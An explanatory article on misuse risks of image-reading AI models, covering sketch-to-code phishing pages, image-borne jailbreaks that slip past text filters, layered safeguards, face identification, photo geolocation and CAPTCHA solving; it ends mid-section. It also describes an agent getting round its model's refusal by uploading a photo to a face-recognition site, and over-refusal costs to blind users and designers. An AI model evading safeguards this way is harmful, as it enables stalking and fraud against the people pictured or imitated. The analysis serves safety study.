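# Misuse risks of AI models that read images and write code from sketches, and the safeguards against them

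## How models read images and turn drawings into code

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images as well as text as input. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, can respond in text, including program code. A person can give such a model a photograph, a screenshot or a pencil drawing of a web page and get back the code for a page that looks like it. Producing working code from a drawing, a mock-up or a screenshot is called sketch-to-code.

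Designers use models that turn sketches into code to try out an idea before anyone has programmed it, and blind people use the same models to get descriptions of photographs and screens. Someone could also use them to copy a bank's login page. Most of the argument about image-reading models comes from the fact that they are dual use, meaning that the same capability serves both legitimate and harmful ends. How much harm this capability adds depends partly on what the models can extract from a picture.

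### From pixels to tokens

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that it represents as lists of numbers (vectors). To use a picture, it needs the picture as vectors too. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book on models that read images, divides them into three parts: a visual encoder, a language model, and a connection that lets the language model use the encoder's output.

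The encoder usually starts by cutting the image into small square patches, 16 pixels on a side in Vo's example. It flattens each patch into a row of numbers and multiplies that row by a learned matrix, which gives one vector per patch. A transformer, the type of neural network also used in language models, then passes information between the patches, so the vector for a patch showing part of a pencil line can reflect the rectangle the line belongs to. A projector converts these vectors, which Vo calls visual tokens, to the size the language model expects. In the common design that *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes, the image tokens are then placed before the tokens of the user's typed text in a single sequence.

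According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 tokens. Each token covers a square 56 pixels wide, enough to hold several letters of small print.

Commercial services convert images into tokens in different ways. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image, which is divided into 1,024 patches and billed as 1,229 tokens. Claude uses one token per patch of 28 × 28 pixels, up to a limit. An A4 page scanned at 1,075 × 1,520 pixels would need 2,145 tokens, which is over the limit, so Anthropic first shrinks it to 924 × 1,307. This reduces the resolution along each side by about a seventh before the model processes the image.

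Models can also read writing in an image, as OpenAI's *Images and vision* notes. The language model receives a typed word as entries from a fixed vocabulary, but it receives a handwritten word spread across the vectors of the image patches the word covers. The same request can therefore take two different numerical forms, and training that works on one may not work on the other.

### From tokens to code

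The language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the user's text and everything it has written so far. It picks one, appends it and repeats. In a notation close to Vo's, with $v$ for the visual tokens, $x$ for the user's text and $c_1, \dots, c_n$ for the tokens of the code:

$$p(c_1,\dots,c_n \mid v,x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(c_i \mid c_1,\dots,c_{i-1},v,x)$$

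A model turns a drawing into code by the same procedure it uses to caption a holiday photograph. It produces code because the request calls for it and because it was trained on many examples. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one collection of two million synthetic screenshots paired with their code and another of 2.56 million pairs from real web pages.

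For most purposes a coarser formula will do. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond NL2Code*, a survey from June 2026, call the basic task direct generation and write it as

$$C_{\text{gen}} = \mathrm{MLLM}(I,\, T_{\text{desc}})$$

where $I$ is the image, $T_{\text{desc}}$ is a text description of what to build and in what kind of code, and MLLM stands for a multimodal large language model. In words: code = model(image, text description). Ordinary code generation has only the text.

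The formula doesn't specify what counts as success, and Zhao and colleagues stress that looking right is different from working correctly. A page looks right if a browser displays something close to the picture, and it works correctly if it also behaves properly when someone clicks, types, goes back or reloads. *State-Aware Generation of Deployable Websites from Visual Prototypes and Requirements* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop with a list of products and a page for each product. A model may reproduce both pages faithfully but never connect them, so that clicking a product does nothing, a fault that no screenshot of the list would reveal.

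### A hand-drawn booking form

Suppose the owner of a small restaurant draws a booking form in pencil. The form has the heading "Book a table", three boxes labelled Name, Date and Guests, a small triangle at the right edge of the Guests box, and a shaded rectangle at the bottom labelled Send. She photographs the sheet and types one line asking for a web page.

Zhang and colleagues break the job into six stages. Visual understanding turns the photograph into tokens that carry the strokes and handwriting. Component recognition identifies the box beside "Date" as a field to fill in, the triangle as a drop-down list and the shaded rectangle as a button. Layout reasoning works out that the three fields belong together in a column above the button. This is difficult because a flat picture doesn't show the invisible containers that hold the fields in place on a real page. During code planning, the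 system chooses plain HTML (the language that describes a page's content) or some larger framework, and during code generation it writes the code. In the verification stage, it displays the finished page, compares it with the photograph and fixes discrepancies.

A model that answers in one go does not separate reading the drawing from writing the code, and it does not check its work. Separating the two stages seems to help. *Perception Before Simulation* (2026) reports a test in which a model had to turn hand-drawn sketches of eight mechanical systems into simulation programs. When the model wrote a structured description of the drawing before the code, it produced 8, 6 and 7 working programs out of 8 for three sets of drawings. When it went straight to code, it produced 2 out of 8 for each set. The test covered only eight systems, but the gap was wide in all three sets.

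The model has to guess whatever the drawing leaves out or leaves unclear. The owner's boxes have slightly different widths, and only she knows whether she meant that. Freehand sketches distort shapes and leave things out, as *AnnoSketch* (2026) points out, and a model may rely too heavily on marks that misrepresent what the person wanted. The drawing doesn't specify colours, typefaces, the largest party size, the order of day and month, or the layout on a phone screen. It also doesn't show how the form should behave. *UI2App* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search box, which might start searching when the user presses Enter, clicks a button or types each letter. All three are correct, and all three look the same in a picture. Similarly, the Send button might clear the form, show a message or open a new page.

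Models fill such gaps with whatever is usual, and sometimes do so even when the picture is clear. In *Pattern over Pixels*, Nguyen, Chaparro and Mastropaolo (2026) took 30 real web pages with repeated elements and altered one element on each, for example by changing the width of one card in a stack or the font size of one menu entry by 10 or 20 per cent. They then gave five models the screenshot and the page's code with the altered value removed, and asked the models to fill it in. On average, the models gave the value of the neighbouring elements in 69.78 per cent of the card cases and 80.22 per cent of the font cases, and the correct value in 21.17 and 7.89 per cent. In one case, a model worked out that the card was about 118 per cent of the normal width, then discarded the figure to match the other cards. The changes were subtle and the surrounding code suggested the wrong answer, so a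 typical user would probably see fewer errors. Still, a restaurant owner who deliberately draws one box wider than the others cannot rely on a model to reproduce the difference.

Instead of guessing, a model can ask the user about a sketch. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes a benchmark called Sketch2Code, which has 731 hand-drawn sketches and a mode in which the model asks the user questions. According to Zhang and colleagues, several rounds of exchange with a simulated user improved results by up to 7.1 per cent.

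A drawing of a booking form doesn't show where bookings go after a guest presses Send, which tables are free on Friday, who may see the guests' names, or what happens when two people want the last table at the same moment. These are matters of storage and server logic, and a model that writes code for them from the photograph alone has made up the rules. Benchmark designers accept this limit. *Vision2Web* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026) sets tasks at three levels. For a single static page, it supplies pictures of the page and the assets to put on it. For several linked pages, it adds a text on how the pages connect. For a complete website with a server and a database, it adds a requirements document, which averages about 4,300 tokens.

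### From a notebook page to whole websites

Programs that turn pictures into interfaces predate multimodal models. The early ones described in Zhang and colleagues' history used image processing to detect buttons and text boxes, then assembled them using hand-written rules. Later ones used trained detectors, and any button the detector missed was left out of the page.

The public first saw a general-purpose model turn a drawing into code on 14 March 2023, when OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4. The company's president, Greg Brockman, photographed a rough website mock-up in a notebook, and the model returned a site in HTML and JavaScript, as Capelouto (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-4 demo shows it can do some truly impressive things*. Few people outside OpenAI could do the same until the company opened image input to developers that November, according to the podcast Latent Space.

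A day after the November announcement, Sawyer Hood, an engineer at the design company Figma, posted a video of a drawing turning into a web page. Hood had used a drawing component from tldraw, a small London firm. Within days tldraw built on the idea to create Make Real, as tldraw's Ruiz recounts in *make real, the story so far*. A user sketched an interface, selected it and pressed a button. The program sent GPT-4 a picture of the selection with instructions to turn it into a working prototype, then placed the prototype next to the drawing, as Willison (2023) described on 16 November in *tldraw/draw-a-ui*. The user could scribble corrections on top of the prototype and press the button again. This time the program also sent the code from the first round, because it could not take a picture of the embedded prototype.

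In 2026 the strongest systems are agents, which are models that use tools, work in many steps, and display and revise their own output. Their pages still often look wrong in the details. On single static pages, He and colleagues found crooked layouts, wrong sizes and wrong colours, and the best system they tested averaged 55.8 out of 100 for appearance. Function can be much worse than appearance. *TaoD2C-Bench* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) uses commercial designs from the Alibaba group to test whether eight models can write code that professional developers would accept. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, scored 85.78 out of 100 on overall appearance but 30.53 on whether its code aligned elements by the rule that expert annotators had set. When Shi and colleagues gave the model the experts' requirements in words, its alignment score rose to 47.22 and its appearance score hardly changed.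 About three quarters of the alignment shortfall therefore remained even when the model no longer had to work out what the designer wanted.

Two other benchmarks show the same split between appearance and function, while on Vision2Web the two scores come out about level:

| Benchmark | Input | Appearance | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWR-Bench, as Zhao and colleagues report it | Video of someone using a page | 64.25% | 24.39% |
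| UI2App, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Screenshots only | 73.2 of 100 | 8.1 of 100 |
| Vision2Web full websites, GPT-5.1 with Pan and colleagues' method | Pictures and a requirements document | 50.1 of 100 | 50.8 of 100 |

The rows use different scales, so they can't be compared with one another. In the UI2App test, the model whose applications looked best ranked fourth of six on function. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first on function but scored only 36.8. An automated judge gave these scores, and Chen and colleagues checked it against people who clicked through 45 of the applications. The last row shows how much results depend on the software around a model. GPT-5.1 averaged 50.4 on complete websites with the method of Pan and colleagues, which keeps a running record of which file implements which part of which picture, compared with 15.7 in a general coding agent. Stronger models have come out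 since these tests, so the figures are better read as a lower bound on what is possible now.

The split between a page's look and its logic can favor misuse, because a phishing page needs to look like the page it imitates far more than it needs working logic. A booking system, by contrast, is useless if it loses bookings.

### Purpose, refusal and control

The image and the text description may not show what the code is for. A model follows the same steps to turn a restaurant owner's form or a forger's copy of someone else's form into code, so any protection has to come from outside that process.

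Developers build some of the safeguards into the model. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, usually by rewarding it for refusing examples of them late in training. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. It may use odd wording, a fictional frame or, with a multimodal model, something in the picture.

Other protections, called system-level safeguards, operate outside the model. Examples include filters that check inputs or outputs, and staff and software that monitor accounts for patterns of abuse. These safeguards can catch a request that the model would have answered, but they work only where the developer controls the service. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model. Whoever runs a copy decides whether to add filters, and can train the model further until it no longer refuses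 requests.

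## Three views of how serious the risk is

People who study AI misuse disagree about how much it matters that a model often can't tell what its code is for. Some think the model adds little to what offenders already have, so protection belongs in browsers, mail filters and other places where attacks reach their targets. Researchers who test multimodal models worry more about the pictures, because a photograph and a sentence that are each harmless can combine into a harmful request. Developers mostly accept that the risk is real but think several layers of safeguards can contain it.

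### Little beyond existing tools

The argument that image input adds little risk rests on the idea of marginal risk, the harm a technology adds beyond what existing tools allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed this idea for open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argue that finding that a model will produce something dangerous is only the first step in assessing its risk, because people may be able to find the same thing with a web search and society may already have defences against it.

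In this view, an analysis of the risk should cover six things. Three describe the world without the model: the threat (including who the offenders are and what resources they have), the harm that already occurs, and the existing defences. The analyst should then give evidence of what the model adds, estimate how easily defenders could adapt, and state the assumptions behind the analysis. The analyst can also compare the model with a more restricted release of it, as long as they check how well the restrictions work.

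Criminals already trade phishing kits, which are ready-made packages of pages that imitate trusted services. Mail filters and browser warnings can already catch a fraudulent page, whether a person or a model wrote it. A model that copies a bank's login page adds risk only to the extent that it improves on the kits, perhaps in price, speed, variety or the skill required. Showing that a model will build the page doesn't measure any of these.

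Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to two threats and reached different conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers and defenders have both used such tools for years and defenders have better access to their own systems. They judged it considerable for sexualised images of real people, altered without their consent. Photo-editing software could already produce such images, but open-weight image generators let people without editing skills make them. Users can also adapt the generators to depict a particular person and run them on a laptop, where the developer can't monitor their use. Older tools existed in both cases, so the existence of phishing kits doesn't show whether sketch-to-code models add much risk. That depends largely on how much skill the new tool makes unnecessary.

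Few studies supply the evidence the framework calls for, which is as much a problem for those who call the risk large as for those who call it small. Kapoor and colleagues found six of seven earlier misuse analyses incomplete, though they added that this didn't mean the analyses were wrong. More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations make no systematic comparison with existing tools. It adds that a comparison on release day can't show how much harm will follow, because people can later train the safety protections out of an open-weight model.

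In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safeguards inside a model would work poorly even if the risk were large. Whether a capability is harmful depends on context, they say, which the model often lacks. For example, a model can't determine whether a persuasive email it writes is for marketing or phishing, because only the attacker knows how the email fits into the rest of the plan. They therefore expect controls inside the model to be either too strict for honest users or useless against determined attackers, and they think this limitation is inherent.

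Narayanan and Kapoor argue that giving the model more context would create a security hazard if it meant wide access to users' personal information. They would rather strengthen defences downstream of the model, such as mail scanning, browser protections, operating system security features and user training. These have developed over decades against human attackers, and AI can improve them. Their argument applies directly to sketch-to-code, since a bank's designer, a fraud-awareness trainer and a thief could all upload the same screenshot with the same request.

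Narayanan and Kapoor credit refusal training with reducing harmful outputs and making misuse somewhat harder for casual offenders. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they concede that the transition won't be smooth by default. An attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt new technology, and many schools, hospitals and small government agencies have weak defences. Restricting access to advanced models might help for a while, they write, but open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They want governments to put their effort into resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

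In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call for "a broad portfolio of defenses" that includes alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. They describe resilience as the most neglected part today and say it must become central. The wording leaves more room for safeguards inside the model than *AI as Normal Technology* did, but resilience is still the priority.

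These writers discuss AI misuse in general, so applying their argument to pictures goes beyond what they wrote. The nearest thing to a direct statement about pictures is in OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the company's safety report on its first widely available image-reading model. In a footnote on several areas it had examined for the text-only version, including weapons development and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, OpenAI concludes that "image input does not meaningfully alter the capabilities for these categories".

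OpenAI's judgement supports the low-risk view for weapons, where the hard parts are knowledge and materials, but gives it weaker support elsewhere. OpenAI offered the judgement as a reason for not concentrating on those areas, and it concerned a model from 2023. The same report lists two abilities that depend on reading images as causes for concern: solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs, and working out where a photograph was taken.

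### Harm in the combination

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduces a benchmark of pictures and texts that are harmless separately but dangerous together. In one example, someone sends a model a photograph looking down from a rooftop, with a text about encouraging the exploration of new worlds. The combination may mean that the person is thinking of suicide, and a cheerful answer could contribute to their death. The benchmark's designers think a safe model should decline or try to dissuade the person.

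The designers counted a picture as harmless if it came from social media or an ordinary user, had not been deliberately distorted, and showed no violence, pornography or other explicit harm. The text could not contain hate speech or openly encourage crime or danger. Earlier benchmarks had put something harmful in the text, the picture or both.

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) labels these cases with $S$ for safe and $U$ for unsafe, and uses the subscripts $t$ and $i$ for the text and the image. A harmless question about a harmful picture is $S_tU_i \to U$, and the rooftop case is $S_tS_i \to U$. A filter that checks the text and the picture separately can catch the harmful picture, at least in principle, but it will flag neither the text nor the picture in the rooftop case.

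To answer the rooftop message safely, a model has to connect the view with the words, recognize what the combination can mean, and predict what its encouragement might lead to. In the benchmark's terms, these abilities are integration, knowledge and reasoning, and a list of forbidden words provides none of them.

Such cases are hard to write. The designers used GPT-4o to draft 1,019 questions from a sample of 2,000 photographs. Of these questions, 964 passed a safety check on the text alone, and human reviewers kept 102. The reviewers selected for difficulty as well as validity, so the numbers don't show how often real users send such combinations, and a weakness that a test designer can find may be rare in practice.

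Some of the earlier tests also measured less than they seemed to. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, found that the text often gives away what is harmful in the picture. In one of their examples the picture shows gambling and the text mentions an online gambling site, so a model can refuse without looking at the picture. If $J$ is a judge that labels inputs safe or unsafe, $T$ the text and $I$ the image, the leak occurs when

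$$J(T,I)=J(T)=\text{unsafe}$$

When the text of a test question already reveals the harm, a judge would reach the same verdict without seeing the picture. On tests like that, safety training on text alone looks about as good as training that includes pictures. Hu and colleagues argue that this is an illusion created by the tests, and that training with pictures is preferable where the text gives nothing away. Their criticism undermines the claim that text training is enough, but it also means that a failure on such a test is poor evidence of a problem with images.

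Even a filter that examines the picture can miss the harm. Oaphy, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *COMIC*, point out that many requests are incomplete until the model works out what they refer to. "Translate this" could refer to any part of a page, and whether it is safe depends on which part the user means and what the user wants done with it. A filter that gives one verdict on the whole input may miss the harm because most of the content is innocent. A filter that first converts the picture into a caption or transcript checks whether the picture contains harmful content, but not what the model is about to do with it. Oaphy and colleagues propose a filter that identifies the requested action and its target, then judges the two together before the model answers. It blocks a request when it can't confidently identify the target, which they acknowledge will turn away some legitimate users.

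Developers and outside testers recognise the problem too. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that image input expands "the risk surface", and that tools that search text for known jailbreaks can't find them when the words are inside a picture. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which also covers six other models, likewise treats the combination of language and vision as a source of risk that needs its own tests.

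The copied login page is only partly a case of this kind. The bank shows the page to everyone, and turning a screenshot into a web page is the most ordinary request a sketch-to-code user can make. A model that processes the screenshot and the request together may detect that the result would imitate a real bank's sign-in form, but it can't determine whether the user works for the bank.

### Several layers of safeguards

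OpenAI found new weaknesses in image input before releasing it in 2023 and decided that it could manage them. It gave the model extra safety training, used safeguards outside the model, and in some cases limited what the model would do. Blind testers wanted descriptions of the people around them and in their photographs, including their faces, which raised concerns about privacy and bias. In response, OpenAI worked on letting the service describe a face without naming the person. This could still meet many of the testers' needs, although some also wanted help recognising people.

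OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September before the model's release, is a more recent statement of this approach. It discusses cyberattacks but not pictures. OpenAI judged that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its risk framework, and delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the protections. It then concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. A company can therefore call a risk manageable in this sense and still consider it severe. The safeguards include refusals, automated classifiers and later detection of abuse, with stricter limits for accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. The company also planned to restrict the most advanced capabilities to a smaller group of users.

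Simple arithmetic shows the appeal of layers. Suppose that a filter, the model's refusals and the monitoring of accounts each miss one harmful request in ten. These are invented figures. If the misses are unrelated, all three safeguards miss the same request one time in a thousand. In general, with $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ for the three misses,

$$P(\text{all miss})=P(M_1)\,P(M_2\mid M_1)\,P(M_3\mid M_1,M_2)$$

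The second and third terms are the chances that a safeguard fails given that the earlier ones have failed. If each is one in two instead of one in ten, the total rises to $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.025$, or one request in forty. A picture that gets a request past the filter may also get it past the model's refusal training, so the safeguards may well fail together. Account monitoring could be more independent because it can draw on a user's behaviour over time.

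OpenAI is judging its own safeguards and has a product to sell, so support from outside the industry makes its view somewhat more credible. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* in September 2026. It argues that society can keep emerging risks "firmly under control" if safeguards, governance and security practices keep pace with the technology. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a research report from August 2026, also describes protection as requiring several measures across training, deployment and governance, and sets out the limitations of each.

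### Where the views meet and part

The three views are largely compatible. A model may be easy to fool with pictures and still add little to crime, if offenders already had other means. It may also add a good deal to crime while the risk remains manageable. OpenAI's 2023 report includes parts of all three views: images make little difference to weapons risks, they get past text-based checks, and a combination of safeguards makes release acceptable.

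The three also largely agree that refusals alone are not enough. Narayanan and Kapoor want most of the defence downstream, OpenAI adds classifiers and monitoring, and Oaphy and colleagues have designed an extra filter. They differ more on whether the weakness inside the model can be fixed. Narayanan and Kapoor think it comes from missing context, so better training won't remove it. Oaphy and colleagues blame filters that judge the wrong thing, which a better design could correct. OpenAI continues to invest in stronger refusals. Each could be right about a different kind of request, since only some harm is visible in the input.

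Four disagreements remain that evidence could narrow.

**How much image input helps offenders.** The benefit depends on the offender's skill and the other tools available. A model that copies web pages may give almost nothing to an experienced criminal with a phishing kit, but more to a beginner who can't program. Many ready-made tools exist for fraud, but there may be fewer for finding out where a stranger's photograph was taken. A single figure for "image input" would hide these differences. Useful evidence would compare what the same people can do with and without the model, or show what offenders actually use.

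A model that refuses a typed request may still answer the same request shown in a picture. If refusals carry over reliably from text to images, much of the case for treating images as a distinct weakness disappears. The rooftop case would remain, because it has no harmful typed version from which the model could have learned to refuse. Many older tests can't show whether refusals carry over, because of the leak that Hu and colleagues describe.

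**Whether refusals hold up against adaptive attackers.** An adaptive attacker changes approach in response to the model's answers, whereas a standard test usually sends each prompt once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$, so a 2 per cent chance per attempt grows to about 64 per cent over 50 attempts. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better. But a provider that monitors use might close the account long before the fiftieth attempt, so supporters of layered safeguards don't accept a successful jailbreak as proof that the whole system has failed. There may be no account to close when someone runs an open-weight model privately.

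**How safeguards affect legitimate users.** Narayanan and Kapoor expect any control strict enough to stop determined attackers to block useful work too. OpenAI admitted before Astra's release that its safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended. With images, the affected users include designers who need a login page and blind people who need to know what is in a photograph. Researchers can count the legitimate requests a model declines, but the count doesn't determine how many such refusals are acceptable to prevent one fraud. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't provide a way to weigh benefits against risks, so people who agreed on every measurement could still disagree about how strict a model should be.

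## What reading images adds to the range of misuse

How much a picture adds to a harmful request depends on what the user could have typed instead. A drawing of a drug molecule adds little if the user knows the drug's name, but a photo of a stranger's face gives the model information that the user could not have typed.

Before releasing GPT-4V in September 2023, OpenAI tested its ability to identify people in images, work out where photos were taken, solve CAPTCHAs and interpret scientific images. Models that read images can also follow instructions that a third party has put in an image, which matters most when the model operates a computer from screenshots.

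### Naming people

A user of a text-only model has to supply a name or some other detail before the model can provide information about a person. With a model that reads images, a photograph can be enough. The people at risk include strangers photographed in the street and anyone who shows their face on an online account kept under another name, and they can't change their face as they could a leaked password.

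OpenAI tested GPT-4V on public collections of photographs of celebrities and members of the US Congress, and used pictures of employees to represent less public people. After safety training, the model refused more than 98 per cent of requests to identify someone, and its accuracy at naming people fell to 0 per cent. Accuracy fell because OpenAI had steered the model away from answering, but the model could still recognise people if a refusal failed. An appendix to OpenAI's report charts how well it could match faces and name prominent people.

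Besides refusing to name people, GPT-4V would not judge whether two photographs showed the same person or state someone's race or age. OpenAI also trained it to decline requests for what the company calls ungrounded inferences, meaning conclusions the picture can't support, such as which of two people is more dangerous.

OpenAI (2025) later tested these refusals with both ordinary and adversarial requests to identify people, and published the results in the safety report on its o3 and o4-mini models. Both models, and the older o1, passed every ordinary test. On the adversarial tests, o3 passed 95 per cent, o4-mini 88 per cent and o1 77 per cent. A model that failed a test may have named the wrong person, which could still harm someone, for instance if a user wrongly connects a stranger with a crime.

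Some developers have their models refuse to name anyone in an image. Anthropic's *Vision*, the current guide to image input for Claude, states this rule, and Amazon's *Image understanding limitations* gives the same one for its Nova models. Google's narrower *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids using biometric data without legally required consent and tracking people without their consent, which leaves room for a model to name a politician in a news photograph. In 2023, OpenAI left open whether models should name public figures such as Alan Turing, and whether blind people, who often want to know who is in a picture, should get special consideration.

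Other rules govern what customers may build. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit facial recognition databases made without the subjects' consent and real-time biometric identification in public spaces. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans using facial recognition to track people without their consent.

An agent might get round its own model's refusal by uploading the photograph to a website that recognises faces. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids agents to use such sites or software. A determined stalker who knows about these services can use them directly, and so gains little from a chatbot that names people. The refusals probably matter more for someone who already has a chatbot open but wouldn't have looked for a specialist tool.

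### Locating photographs

A person could always describe a street to a text-only model and ask where it might be, but they had to notice the useful details first. A model that reads images can find those details in the photograph itself. *Where on Earth?* (2025), which introduces a test of this ability, lists stalking, targeted harassment and illicit tracking among the possible abuses. Deleting the location data that a phone stores in an image file does not stop a model from locating the photograph, because the model works from the visible scene. Anthropic says Claude does not receive that data.

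The ability to work out where a photo was taken also has good uses. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, mention disaster response, navigation and geography teaching. Journalists use it to verify where pictures come from. In June 2025, the investigative group Bellingcat ran 500 location tests, described in GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. OpenAI's o4-mini-high performed best, but Google Lens, an image search tool that journalists already used, beat most of the other models. Switching from Google Lens to a chatbot in mid-2025 would therefore have given many users worse results.

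In 2023, OpenAI was somewhat reassured that GPT-4V could in most cases name, at best, the city where a photo was taken. Two years later, Grainge and colleagues tested 25 models on four sets of images. The models did poorly on generic street scenes but reached 61 per cent accuracy on pictures resembling those on social media. This pattern is bad for privacy because an offender is most likely to have the pictures people share.

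Results from 2026 seem to conflict. *GeoAgent* (2026) lets a model move through a place before it guesses, and finds that every model tested had a lower median error than the people in its comparison. *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026) tests 23 models and finds none that matches expert players of GeoGuessr, an online game about guessing locations. A third test, in *Not Where You Think* (2026), comes from research on protecting photographs against this kind of analysis. All three include Google's Gemini 3 Flash:

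| Test | Who or what guessed | Error | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GeoAgent* | Gemini 3 Flash | 5 km | Median |
| *GeoAgent* | People | 995.9 km | Median |
| *Not Where You Think* | Gemini 3 Flash | 9.24 km | Median |
| *Not Where You Think* | Gemini 3 Flash | 520.93 km | Mean |
| *GeoGuesser Bench* | Gemini 3 Flash | 838 km | Distance equivalent to the mean score |
| *GeoGuesser Bench* | Expert players | 70.2 km | Distance equivalent to the mean score |

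Part of the conflict comes from the choice of average. Half of Gemini's guesses in *Not Where You Think* landed within 9.24 km of the right spot, but a small number of enormous misses pulled the mean up to more than 500 km. *GeoGuesser Bench* also works from a mean. It uses the game's scoring, in which a perfect guess earns 5,000 points. The published figures fit the formula

$$s \approx 5000\,e^{-d/1492}$$

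where $s$ is the score and $d$ the error in kilometres. The benchmark averages the scores, counting an invalid answer as zero, and converts the average back into a distance. A model that is often nearly right and sometimes hopelessly wrong therefore looks mediocre. The images and procedures also differ, so the scoring may not account for the whole gap.

For someone worried about being found, the share of accurate guesses matters more than the average. In *Not Where You Think*, Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.71 per cent of the photographs at street level and 58.48 per cent within 25 km. For OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, the figures were 16.95 and 48.38 per cent. The procedure was designed to get the most out of the models, so a casual question would probably produce less accurate guesses. Still, placing one photograph in four at street level is well beyond the limit that reassured OpenAI in 2023.

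The human comparisons differ even more than the models' results. The experts in *GeoGuesser Bench* were far more accurate than the people in *GeoAgent*, though their score was raised by counting the better of two players' guesses in each round. To judge marginal risk, the model should be compared with the people who would misuse it. A jealous former partner, for example, is unlikely to be an expert at guessing locations. If the people in *GeoAgent* are a fair guide to ordinary skill, the model adds a great deal to that person's ability to locate a photo, while a professional investigator may gain mostly speed.

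Some models decline to answer, which also affects the scores. In the synthetic rounds of *GeoGuesser Bench*, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 scored zero only when they abstained. On the rounds they answered, they averaged 4,324 and 4,419 points, more than the 4,221 of GPT-5.4, which answered all 80. The two models may have skipped the hard rounds, but a model with a low average can still be accurate when it answers.

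Developers restrict identifying where a photograph was taken less directly than they restrict naming the people in it. OpenAI's 2023 list of refusals for GPT-4V includes identity and sensitive traits but not location. Current policies mostly prohibit certain purposes. Anthropic bars users from locating the people behind anonymous activity to harass or harm them, and from tracking anyone's physical location without consent. Google also prohibits tracking people without consent. A user can upload a photograph of a street and ask "Where is this?" without revealing any of these purposes.

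Researchers have suggested rules that a model could apply to the picture itself. *Where on Earth?* calls for training models to decline requests for very precise locations, and for records that would make large-scale abuse harder to automate. One policy tested in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) matches the precision of the answer to the scene. The model may name a landmark exactly if it is clearly the subject. It gives at most a country or city for a moderately sensitive scene, and no location for a private setting or a picture of a child.

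This graded rule would hinder tourists and journalists less than a blanket refusal would, but some pictures fit more than one category. For example, a selfie outside a well-known café shows a public place and also reveals where a particular person has been.

### Solving CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA protects a website only as long as programs are worse than people at solving it. Most CAPTCHAs are visual, so a text-only model can't attempt them. A model that can solve them harms websites and their users, rather than anyone in the picture, by letting automated programs do things reserved for people, such as opening accounts.

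In 2023, OpenAI was concerned that a powerful puzzle solver available to anyone would weaken a security measure against bots and let AI systems use services intended for humans. AI use of these services is less clearly a harm now that people send agents to run errands. An agent booking a table for its owner may face the same puzzle as a spammer's program.

Tests from 2025 show models catching up on some CAPTCHA puzzles and failing badly on others. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) covers 20 modern types. It leaves out distorted letters and simple picture sorting because basic recognition programs can already solve them, so a multimodal model adds little risk there. People solved 93.3 per cent of the puzzles, and every agent tested fell well short. By December, the strongest models in *COGNITION* (2025), including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved about 50 to 60 per cent of puzzles on the first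 try. Better instructions helped with puzzles that mainly require recognising things, but six types, including ones based on counting or precise positions, stayed difficult.

*MCA-Bench* (2025) shows that the ability varied widely by type of puzzle. Given two attempts, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 98 per cent of one type of pattern puzzle and 84 per cent of puzzles that require picking out letters in order. It solved 22 per cent of sliding-block puzzles and 1 per cent of puzzles that require rearranging a picture cut into nine pieces. People scored 87.5 per cent or higher on the same benchmark.

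More attempts barely helped. GPT-4o's success on sliding blocks rose from 22 per cent with two attempts to 22.5 per cent with five. If each attempt had been an independent try with the same chance of success, five would have solved about 46 per cent:

$$1-(1-0.22)^{5/2}\approx 0.46$$

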